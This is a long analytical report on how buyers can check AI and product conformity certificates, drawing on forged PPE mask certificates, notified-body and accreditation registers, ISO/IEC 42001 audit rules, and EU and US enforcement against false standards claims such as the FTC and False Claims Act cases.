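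Courts are a slower safeguard. Prescrire, an independent French medical journal, concludes from the PIP case that judges have a fundamental role in holding manufacturers and notified bodies to account. The threat of damages should make assessors more careful. But the women in the PIP case could show which implant they had received and what it had done to them, while many people harmed by an AI system could not identify the system or show what it had done.

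Other parts of the experience with medical devices apply poorly to AI. A laboratory can test whether an implant contains NuSil, but deciding whether an AI system is accurate enough is partly a matter of judgement. Every breast implant also needed assessment by a notified body, whereas most high-risk AI systems do not.

Device regulators began with about 80 notified bodies and could do without some of the worst, but the AI Act begins with none, so strict designation will delay the first assessments before it improves any. Device assessors without listed standards could also turn to documents the industry had used for years, such as IEC 62304, but AI has few equivalents. An assessor deciding today which drafts and international documents represent the state of the art in testing a biometric system for bias will have to rely largely on personal judgement, and a provider that dislikes the answer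 can ask another body before applying.

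## Forged and out-of-scope certificates: the experience with CE marking

A company that dislikes what assessors tell it can also bypass them. It can put the CE marking on an unassessed product, forge a certificate in the name of a respected notified body, or buy a genuine document from a body that has no authority over that kind of product. All three look much the same to the buyer, who sees a mark and a page with a logo, but each requires a different check to detect.

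All three appeared together in spring 2020, when hospitals and town councils across Europe were buying protective masks from sellers they had never dealt with.

### What a mask needed

FFP2 and FFP3 masks, which filter fine particles out of the air, belong to the highest risk category of the EU regulation on personal protective equipment (PPE). The European Safety Federation's *Suspicious certificates for PPE* (2020), a running list from the trade association of PPE suppliers, describes how these masks are certified. A notified body examines the type of mask and issues an "EU type examination certificate". A notified body also monitors production, and that body's four-digit number follows the CE marking.

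Manufacturers can't assess the conformity of FFP2 masks on their own. Some of the Chinese documents that the federation collected wrongly put these masks in category I, which allows self-assessment. A biometrics provider under the AI Act would also gain the option of self-assessment by wrongly recording a standard as applied "in full".

The Commission allowed some flexibility for masks that authorities bought for health workers during the crisis, but the masks still had to give the protection claimed.

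### Genuine documents from the wrong bodies

In March 2020 Lithuania's Central Prison Hospital received 3,000 FFP2 masks in boxes with the CE marking. The supporting documents came from Ente Certificazione Macchine (ECM), an Italian certification company that was a notified body for radio equipment and certain medical devices, but not for PPE. *Questionable Paperwork Lets Fake and Faulty Masks Flood Europe* (2020), an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, reports that nobody had tested the masks to European standards. The manufacturer's masks also had ECM's number printed after the CE marking, which ECM called a misuse.

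OCCRP and its partners verified 66 ECM certificates for PPE from that year. In at least ten cases, goods with ECM certificates later set off safety alerts or failed tests. The reporters were following suspicious orders, so these cases don't give a failure rate. Tests in Sweden are more informative, and there masks with fake or questionable papers failed the minimum requirements more than half the time. The rest passed, which fits the European Safety Federation's warning that a mask with worthless papers may still be safe.

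ECM replied that its certificates were voluntary and that its Chinese customers knew they still needed a notified body. Some manufacturers may have known this, but the European Safety Federation had the impression that many thought they had bought full compliance. A manufacturer's knowledge also does not help a hospital at the other end of the supply chain. A Lithuanian importer called the documents "pre-certificates", a category that does not exist in EU law. In late April ECM was still offering a "secondary verification of CE conformity" for €20,000, roughly what an authorised body charged for a real assessment.

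The Italian accreditation body explained how such documents misled people. In Accredia's *Circolare Informativa DC N.07/2020* (2020), it wrote that most of them made ample use of harmonised standards, EU laws and the CE logo to suggest a valid type certificate. It asked all accredited bodies to stop issuing them during the emergency. Accredia itself wasn't sure of the rules, and had asked the Commission and the European accreditors whether accredited bodies could issue such documents at all. (OCCRP quotes similar words as a rebuke of ECM, but the circular names no company. Accredia's *Provvedimenti sanzionatori* (2020) records "minor" sanctions against ECM and another Italian body, Celab, a month later.)

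The European Commission gave a clear answer only in September 2022, after the practice had spread to machines for explosive environments, civil explosives and fireworks. Its note to national authorities, *Voluntary certification for products subject of EU technical harmonisation legislation*, states that a notified body may not use its number for laws outside its notification, and that a voluntary certificate may not carry the CE marking. It adds that even where the law requires no outside assessment, only a body notified for that area may call its document a "certificate".

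### Forgeries, and forgeries of worthless papers

The European Safety Federation also collected falsified certificates in the names of five real notified bodies for PPE, including BSI and the Belgian textile institute Centexbel. Other certificates used less likely names, and one for a mask bore the name and address of the École Supérieure du Bois, a French institute that works on construction products.

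Some forgers copied certificates that would have been useless even if genuine. Henk Vanhoutte, secretary general of the European Safety Federation, told OCCRP that anyone who falsifies a document had "better falsify something that is at least legally valid". The Lithuanian port of Klaipėda, for example, bought 30,000 masks with forged certificates in the name of ICR Polska, a Polish body notified for machinery and radio equipment but not for PPE.

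Looking up ECM, ICR Polska and Celab in the Commission's public database exposed the problem, because their entries did not include PPE. This check worked whether the certificate was genuine or forged. Checking the 22 Chinese institutes on the federation's list was even simpler, because no Chinese institute can issue an EU type examination certificate. The database could not expose a good forgery of a BSI certificate, because BSI is notified for PPE. Only BSI could confirm that it had not issued the document.

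### What the registers contain and omit

The Commission's NANDO database lists the products a body is notified for as well as the laws, and a reader who checks only the law can wrongly conclude that a body may certify a particular product. The Italian institute ISET, for example, was notified for some kinds of personal protective equipment, but not for masks. Designations under the AI Act will also cover some products but not others.

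NANDO lists notified bodies but not the certificates they issue, so a search there cannot reveal a certificate forged in the name of a competent body. The AI Act's database of high-risk systems should partly fill this gap, because providers must enter the number of any certificate issued by a notified body and upload a copy. However, the entries for police and migration systems will not be public.

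A buyer has to check with the issuer to find out whether a certificate is genuine. BSI provides a link in the original PDF and a searchable directory. The directory is safer, since a forger who can alter a PDF can also alter its link. The European Safety Federation warns that a "valid" reply from an issuer's website means only that the issuer recognises the document as its own. ECM, for example, could truthfully have confirmed a certificate that had no legal value.

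The buyer should also check that the certificate matches the document its reference number belongs to. One forged declaration of conformity for PPE carried a Chinese testing company's real reference number for a document about a forehead thermometer. ICR Polska's lookup tool did not distinguish "invalid" certificates from "fake" ones. A buyer who got a negative result could not tell whether the supplier had lied or ICR Polska had withdrawn a genuine document, as it did with everything it issued between 1 and 26 March 2020.

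IAF CertSearch, the global register of management system certificates, shows both whether a certificate is valid and whether its issuer is accredited for that standard, according to *IAF CertSearch*, an announcement from the British accreditation body UKAS. The International Accreditation Forum required accredited certification bodies to upload their certificates by 26 October 2024 (IAF, 2023). This rule covers only management systems, so the register was not built for product certificates or those issued by notified bodies.

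Even for management systems, the register has gaps. Under principles adopted by IAF (2022), an accreditation body may leave data out if it can justify doing so, for instance because of privacy or security laws. In *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, the German accreditation body DAkkS announces that it does not enforce the upload rule. It argues that sending certificate data to the register without the client's written consent would breach the confidentiality rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 among particularly sensitive schemes, alongside nuclear and aerospace standards.

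A German company with a valid AI certificate may therefore be missing from CertSearch. DAkkS still lets certification bodies confirm a certificate to anyone who has its number, so a buyer should first ask the supplier for that number and treat a refusal as some reason for doubt.

### From a certificate number to a scope

Ente Certificazione Macchine (ECM)'s *Certificate of Compliance* (2020), No. 0H200402S.WCP0O46, is for a "disposable civilian mask" in two sizes. A copy hosted for an online shop has the file name "Children Face masks CE". The copy may be a forgery, since many ECM certificates were forged.

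The certificate cites EN 149:2001+A1:2009, the right standard for filtering masks, and the right EU regulation. Someone who checked only the standard's number and edition would find nothing wrong. The first bad sign is the certificate's title, "Certificate of Compliance", because the law requires an "EU type examination certificate".

The digits 200402 in the number match the issue date, 2 April 2020, and seem to encode it. ECM could confirm whether it had issued that number for those two models. If it had not, the certificate would be a forgery and no further search would be needed.

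If ECM recognised the certificate number, the buyer would then look up ECM in NANDO. ECM is notified body 1282, and its entry did not include Regulation 2016/425 on PPE. The certificate therefore cannot support a CE marking on a mask, even if it is genuine. ECM's accreditation doesn't change this, because type examination also requires a notification for the product.

A careful reader would have reached the same conclusion from the remark in the middle of the page. There, ECM states that it issued the document "on a voluntary basis" after finding the manufacturer's technical documentation satisfactory for ECM's own mark. In a further note, ECM tells the manufacturer to consult a notified body "if necessary", though this is always necessary for a mask of this kind.

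### Who may audit against ISO/IEC 42001

A buyer can trace an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in much the same way, from its number to the certification body and then to that body's accreditation. The accreditation has to list ISO/IEC 42001, because a body with years of accredited work on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, may have no accreditation for AI.

Since July 2025 accreditors have had a specific standard for this, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. The leader of an audit team must have taken part in three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027 audits against ISO/IEC 27001 count instead. These requirements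 are modest, and a team with little experience of the client's kind of AI could meet them by bringing in the missing knowledge.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits under another name, or outsource the certification work. If a client withholds source code or raw data as confidential, the body has to decide whether it can audit properly without them, and refuse to go ahead if it can't.

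ISO/IEC 42006 also requires every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it and to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A buyer who has the full certificate can therefore use it to refute a claim about an "ISO/IEC 42001 certified chatbot", but companies usually show only the badge.

These requirements do not bind a certification body that does not seek accreditation. It can issue a certificate with the same standard number, a signature and a seal, and most buyers will see no difference between that certificate and an accredited one. The audit may have been careful, but no accreditation authority has checked the auditor. Accredited certificates usually also carry the accreditation body's symbol, but it is about as easy to copy as the CE marking.

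Company names can mislead too. A question answered by European Accreditation (2017), the association of European accreditors, concerned a group that sold training and advice under one brand, while only a subsidiary with a slightly different name was accredited. The association replied that the important factor was whether a certificate could be traced to the accredited body. The mask forgers exploited similar confusion with a certificate from "BSI Test Limited, London", which the real BSI disowned.

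The last thing to read is the scope statement. If the Antwerp recruitment firm's certificate covered only its payroll forecasting software, a check of every register would show that the certificate was genuine, current and accredited, but the certificate still would not cover the tool that ranks applicants.

### Using a certificate in advertising

ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits presenting a management system certificate as product certification, and this also applies to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to European Accreditation's *Clients reference to certification body*, a mark and its accompanying text must leave no ambiguity about what was certified or which body certified it.

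Certification bodies turn this into rules for their clients, and the details vary. NQA (2022) never allows its marks on a product, which includes the type label. It allows the marks on packaging if they clearly refer to the management system. The accompanying statement must name the company or brand, the standard and NQA. Control Union's *Use of marks and logos* is stricter and also bans marks and statements of certification from packaging.

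These rules were written for boxes and labels, which software doesn't have. A badge on a chatbot's screen seems closest to a type label, so it would break both sets of rules. The same badge on a page about the company's management would be fine if it named the standard and the certification body. A product page in an app store is harder to classify, so the safest course is to use a full sentence, such as "The company's AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by NQA", with no logo beside the product's name.

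A product mark can still be legitimate. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certification body to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as one element of a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, but the scheme would have its own requirements for the product. A buyer who sees such a mark should look for those requirements and for an accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065.

### "AI Act certified" and "NIST certified"

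Sellers already offer badges for AI, but no authority or court appears to have documented a company misleading customers with an "AI Act certified" or "NIST certified" badge. Buyers may soon encounter such badges, though the offers don't indicate how often.

CertifyAI's *EU AI Act Compliant* advertises certificates for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One package consists of a ten-question self-assessment, automated checks and a place to upload evidence, and the price list shows no human review for it. A company that passes gets a public certificate, and the site lists "Legal Defense" among the reasons to buy one. A self-assessment may help a company find gaps, but the AI Act gives such a certificate no legal effect.

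Nemko, an established testing company, markets its *AI Trust Mark* as a bridge between AI governance and product compliance. Private marks like this are legitimate, and a thorough assessment by an experienced tester could be more useful to a buyer than a provider's own check. The danger is that sellers may present such a mark as legally recognised. They did this with ECM's voluntary mark in the case of the masks, and it misled people even though that mark also had published rules.

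Many future AI Act badges would be unlawful under the reasoning in the Commission's 2022 note. The note predates the Act, but the Act uses the same system of CE marking and notified bodies. None of the Act's designation codes covers recruitment tools, so by that reasoning it would always be wrong to call a hiring tool "AI Act certified", however good the audit. But the note is an interpretation by Commission officials, and a court could be more lenient towards a private certificate clearly labelled as one.

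A claim to be "NIST certified" is easier to judge because NIST does not certify anyone against its AI framework, so there is no register where a genuine certificate could appear.

### What a register can expose

Registers work best for detecting documents from bodies that lack the authority to issue them. With only a notified body's number, a buyer can use NANDO to check whether the body acted outside its scope, without help from the supplier or the issuer. An accreditation body's public list of scopes allows the same check for ISO/IEC 42001, as long as the buyer looks up the exact legal entity.

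A forged certificate is harder to expose because the buyer has to check it against the issuer's records. If the issuer keeps a good public directory, a search takes a minute. If it doesn't, the buyer has to write to the issuer and wait, and in 2020 many buyers felt they could not wait. A forger can also copy a genuine certificate in full and use it to sell a different product. The buyer can then detect the fraud only by checking the model name or the product itself.

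A CE marking with no assessment behind it may leave nothing to look up. Masks at least needed a number after the mark, and the number led to ECM. Most high-risk AI systems will go through internal control and lawfully carry a mark without a number. An employer comparing a hiring tool that its maker assessed properly with one that nobody assessed will see the same digital mark on both. Both may also appear in the EU's database, because providers fill in their own entries. An authority would have to demand the technical documentation and read it to tell the tools apart.

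## Whether penalties after sale reach false claims about standards

An authority that finds a false reference to a standard in a provider's documentation can order a correction and, in many cases, impose a fine. The same reference in a brochure is harder to punish, because the AI Act's penalties mostly concern documents that the Act requires. Advertising falls under older laws, which competitors and consumer groups often enforce.

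### What each EU rule covers

| Rule | Claims it covers | Sanction | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 83 | Missing or wrong CE marking, declaration or registration of a high-risk system | Order to correct, then restriction or withdrawal | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 99(4) | A provider's breach of its duties on the declaration, marking and assessment | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | The same dates |
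| AI Act, Article 99(5) | Misleading answers to authorities or notified bodies | Up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2025 |
| Regulation 765/2008, Article 30 | CE markings on products that may not carry them, and misleading lookalikes | Set by each country, possibly criminal | 1 January 2010 |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Unauthorised quality marks and false claims of approval, made to consumers | Set by each country | 12 December 2007 |
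| Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive | Deceptive advertising to businesses | Set by each country, often a court order to stop | 12 December 2007 |

Article 83 treats a wrongly affixed CE marking or an incorrect declaration as a formal fault. The authority first tells the provider to correct it and restricts or withdraws the system only if the fault persists.

Fines come under a separate article, reproduced in *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's penalty rules. It lists breaches of the provider's duties under Article 16, which include drawing up the declaration and affixing the marking. The declaration must cite the harmonised standards used, so a provider that cites one it never applied has probably breached the duty to draw it up. A false claim about ISO/IEC 42001 on the provider's website does not breach that duty.

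Legislators postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter but kept the original date of 2 August 2026 for Section 5, which contains the rules on the declaration and the CE marking. However, those rules concern only high-risk systems, and the postponed Section 1 sets out which systems are high-risk. No authority can therefore have fined a provider yet for a false declaration under the Act.

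*Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the fine for misleading information to information supplied "in reply to a request". A biometrics company that falsely states in its application to a notified body that it has applied a standard in full is arguably not replying to a request. If the assessor then asks about a particular clause and the company repeats the false claim, the fine applies.

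The Commission's AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. Under the 2026 amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union, the office can send a company an informal request. The company may ignore the request, but any answer it gives must be correct. The office can fine breaches of any applicable provision, including ones that Article 99(4) does not list. It must also publish its decisions and name the parties, and this publicity could matter more to a large company than the fine.

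The maximum fines are low for small companies because the lower of the two limits applies to them. Since the amendment, it also applies to slightly larger "small mid-caps". An authority could fine a small supplier with a turnover of €10 million at most €300,000 for a false declaration. If the declaration won the supplier a contract that earned €300,000 in profit, the fine alone would not deter it even if detection were certain. Having to withdraw the system could cost the supplier much more.

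### The CE marking and consumer law

Regulation 765/2008 allows the CE marking only on products for which EU law provides for it. Since the AI Act does so only for high-risk systems, the maker of an ordinary spam filter has no right to use the marking under the Act. Whether the 2008 regulation itself covers stand-alone software is less certain, because its drafters had physical goods in mind. The regulation also prohibits marks and inscriptions on a product that could mislead people about the meaning or form of the CE marking. This prohibition would probably cover a round "EU AI Act" badge with the letters CE in the middle, but probably not an ISO/IEC 42001 badge.

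The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, so nobody has to prove that a consumer was misled. One is displaying a quality mark without authorisation. Another is claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not, or making such a claim without complying with the terms of the approval. Under the second part of that rule, a company that puts its ISO/IEC 42001 badge on a consumer chatbot against the certification body's rules probably breaks the directive, even though its certificate is genuine.

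But employers, banks and hospitals are not consumers. The invented Antwerp firm advertises its recruitment tool as "CE-certified and ISO/IEC 42001-certified, independently proven fair under the EU AI Act". Its declaration and CE marking are in order, so the AI Act's penalties for faults in them do not apply. No authority has asked the firm a question, and the firm sells only to employers. That leaves the directive on advertising to businesses, which has no list of banned practices. Someone would have to persuade a court that the slogan deceives employers and is likely to affect their decisions or harm a competitor.

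A rival supplier is the obvious party to challenge a false claim. Both advertising directives require countries to let those with a legitimate interest, including competitors, go to court or complain to an authority. German courts have ruled that "CE-tested" is misleading advertising because manufacturers affix the mark themselves, and "CE-certified" is open to the same objection. Anyone who suspects an infringement of the AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, but a false claim is grounds for a complaint only if it infringes the Act. Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over infringements of the Act since 27 July 2026.

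European authorities have used consumer law against AI companies. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, over how it warned users that its chatbot can produce false information, but the case did not concern a standard. A ruling on a misapplied AI standard could exist and be little known, because such disputes go to national courts and often end in a settlement or an unpublished order.

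### Encryption and face recognition

The United States has a longer record. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, relied on NIST's work in two cases it brought. The FTC does not have to show that a company intended to deceive.

Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold Dentrix G5, software in which dentists store patient records. Its brochure advertised "encryption" and said it "plays a key role in your efforts to stay compliant" with the security standards of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Henry Schein Practice Solutions, Inc*, alleged that the database supplier had warned the company in November 2010, well before the launch, that its method was weaker than standard encryption and that nobody had tested it publicly. NIST guidance recommended a different method, AES. Dentists who encrypted data as NIST advised did not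 have to notify patients of a breach, so a dentist who believed the brochure might wrongly have decided not to notify patients after a theft.

In June 2013 a US government cybersecurity team publicly described the method as a "weak obfuscation algorithm", and the supplier agreed to rename it "Data Camouflage". Schein kept advertising encryption for another seven months. The settlement announced by the FTC (2016) required Schein to pay $250,000, tell its customers the truth and stop making misleading claims about encryption and regulatory compliance. Schein described the matter as a disagreement over a word and admitted no wrongdoing.

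IntelliVision advertised its face recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* compares these claims with NIST's published tests of algorithms the company had submitted. The algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 none ranked among the 100 best at recognising two pictures of the same person. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those pictures.

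The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends partly on the test category. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that another IntelliVision algorithm came 74th and 95th in two other NIST test categories. But even 74th place is a poor basis for claiming one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

IntelliVision also advertised that its system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". The FTC alleged that the company's own tests were insufficient to support such an unqualified claim, so it did not have to show that the system could be fooled.

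The FTC's announcement of the settlement mentions no payment. This reflects a general weakness of the FTC, which usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software and requires competent testing to support any future claim about accuracy, bias or spoofing. Each violation of the order can cost the company up to $51,744. The FTC made the order final in January 2025, and it runs for 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025).

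### Scores that contractors gave themselves

The False Claims Act, a US law from the Civil War, has larger penalties but applies only to claims for government money. The company must have acted "knowingly", which includes recklessness but not an honest mistake. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money the government recovers.

Many of the recent cases concern NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. Contractors score themselves, starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, down to a minimum of −203.

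MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. The difference is almost four-fifths of the scale. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* adds that the company had put only 22 percent of the controls in place.

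MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It then submitted an outside score of 57 and reached 110 in May 2024. Unlike most companies that settle, it admitted the facts.

LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 (National Law Review, *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement*, 2026), but government assessors gave it −170 (Department of Justice, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*).

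The closest case to a misapplied citation on a product involves Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines. The government contends that the company falsely represented its software as adhering to cybersecurity standards, including ISO and NIST standards (Department of Justice, *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* (2025) explains that, in the settlement agreement, the government maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. This matters for AI because a buyer may discover a failure to follow a standard long before anyone can prove harm. Illumina settled without a finding of liability, so no court has tested the theory in this case.

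Other cases have followed the same pattern:

- In May 2025 a defence contractor and the company that had bought part of its business settled for $8.4 million over contract terms that required NIST SP 800-171. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the buyer had become the "successor in liability", so acquiring a company can mean acquiring its false claims.
- Swiss Automation, a machining company, settled for about $420,000 in December 2025 over the same NIST document, according to Lollar, in *NIST SP Standards Strike Again*.
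- Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over the cybersecurity terms of a defence contract, as the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) announced in September.
- ILC Dover and a sister company, which supply the Army and NASA, settled for $13 million in November 2026. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports that the allegations included missing security plans and unsafe cloud storage between 2018 and 2024. The companies admitted no liability.

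### How the false claims came to light

Insiders started most of the False Claims Act cases. The MORSECORP whistleblower was the company's head of security, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. Illumina's was a former director responsible for products already on the market, and ILC Dover's was a former director of cybersecurity. Whistleblowers also started the $8.4 million case and, according to Smoak's *Honeywell Aerospace to Pay Over $2M* (2026), the Honeywell case.

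The MORSECORP whistleblower received a reward of $851,000, the one at Illumina $1.9 million and the one at ILC Dover $2.35 million, each between 18 and 20 percent of the settlement. The EU protects whistleblowers from retaliation, including those who report infringements of the AI Act, but gives them no share of a fine. A head of security in Antwerp would therefore have much less financial incentive to report a false claim than one in Massachusetts.

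Outside assessors found the errors at both LOGZONE and MORSECORP, but a correct finding can change nothing if only the client reads the report. LOGZONE's assessors worked for the government, which could act on the score. MORSECORP's consultant reported to the company, which left the false score in place for almost 11 months.

The Schein case began when a security researcher identified the weakness and explained it to a blogger, who complained to the FTC, according to *Henry Schein settles FTC charges it misled customers about encryption* (DataBreaches.net, 2016). Neither the researcher nor the blogger was a customer or a competitor. In the IntelliVision case, the decisive evidence was test data that NIST had published online, though the FTC did not say what first drew its attention to the company.

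None of the official announcements credits a competitor, so they offer no evidence that rivals police each other. A rival could have looked up IntelliVision's results as easily as the FTC did, but no rival could have inspected MORSECORP's network. US competitors can sue over false advertising, but they generally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just that the advertiser had no evidence for it. Some may also avoid suing because it could invite scrutiny of their own marketing.

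### Whether the penalties are large enough

Illumina paid $9.8 million, including $4.3 million in restitution, or about 2.3 times what the government treated as its own loss. If Illumina's gain from the false claims equaled that loss, a penalty on that scale would deter a company only if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 44 percent. Legal costs and a damaged reputation lower that threshold somewhat, and it falls further because a company's profit on a sale is usually smaller than the buyer's loss.

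The real chance of being caught is probably far below 44 percent. The Justice Department announced its initiative on cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and MORSECORP's settlement in spring 2025 was only the ninth under it, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Tens of thousands of companies hold sensitive defence information. Most may well report honest scores, but MORSECORP's and LOGZONE's badly wrong scores went uncorrected for more than two years.

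SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* describes how the US Defense Department is gradually introducing CMMC, a programme under which many contractors will need an outside assessment before they can win certain contracts. The department evidently concluded that self-assessment backed by the threat of a lawsuit was not enough, even with a precise scoring system and generous rewards for whistleblowers. Most high-risk AI systems in the EU will rely on self-assessment without such a scoring system or such rewards.

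### Whether vague wording escapes

These companies may have been caught because their claims were unusually definite. A score of 104 is either right or wrong, so a careful marketing department would prefer a vaguer phrase such as "aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework".

The FTC cases weaken this objection. The Schein advertisements quoted in the complaint never mention NIST or state that Dentrix G5 met any standard. The FTC still found that they implied the software provided industry-standard encryption and helped dentists protect data as the law required. "Helps you meet your obligations under the AI Act" is much the same kind of claim.

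Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, addressed vague claims in the IntelliVision case. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he declined to decide what "bias" means and accepted that people reasonably disagree about it. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he wrote, it had to "bear the burden of substantiating all reasonable interpretations", one of which was equal error rates for different groups.

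Under this approach, vagueness makes a claim riskier for the seller. A company that calls its product "NIST-aligned" would need evidence that it had applied most of the framework, if reasonable buyers understand the phrase that way. European courts can reach a similar result because both advertising directives let them require the advertiser to prove a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient.

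This argument has limits. Ferguson was explaining one vote, although he relied on FTC policies from 1984, and IntelliVision settled before any judge could consider the argument. In both cases, the FTC could also compare the claim with something specific, a recommended encryption method in one and published error rates in the other. With NIST's AI framework, a company could argue that "aligned" reasonably means "partly adopted". The FTC might then need a survey of what buyers understood, and it probably would not pay for one over a phrase in a brochure. A European court might not regard "aligned" as a factual claim.

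Under the False Claims Act, ambiguity is a poor defence for a company that believed its claim was false. The US Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about pharmacy prices, that a defendant's knowledge depends on what it believed at the time, not on whether its lawyers can later find an innocent reading. Proving belief usually takes internal emails or a witness, which is another reason these cases depend heavily on insiders.

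Buyers can remove much of the vagueness before they sign. MORSECORP's contracts required every control in a named NIST document, so a consultant could count the missing ones. A school that buys exam-marking software could likewise require the supplier to test for bias under the measurement part of NIST's framework and hand over the results. A supplier with no results would then have broken the contract, regardless of how "aligned" is interpreted.
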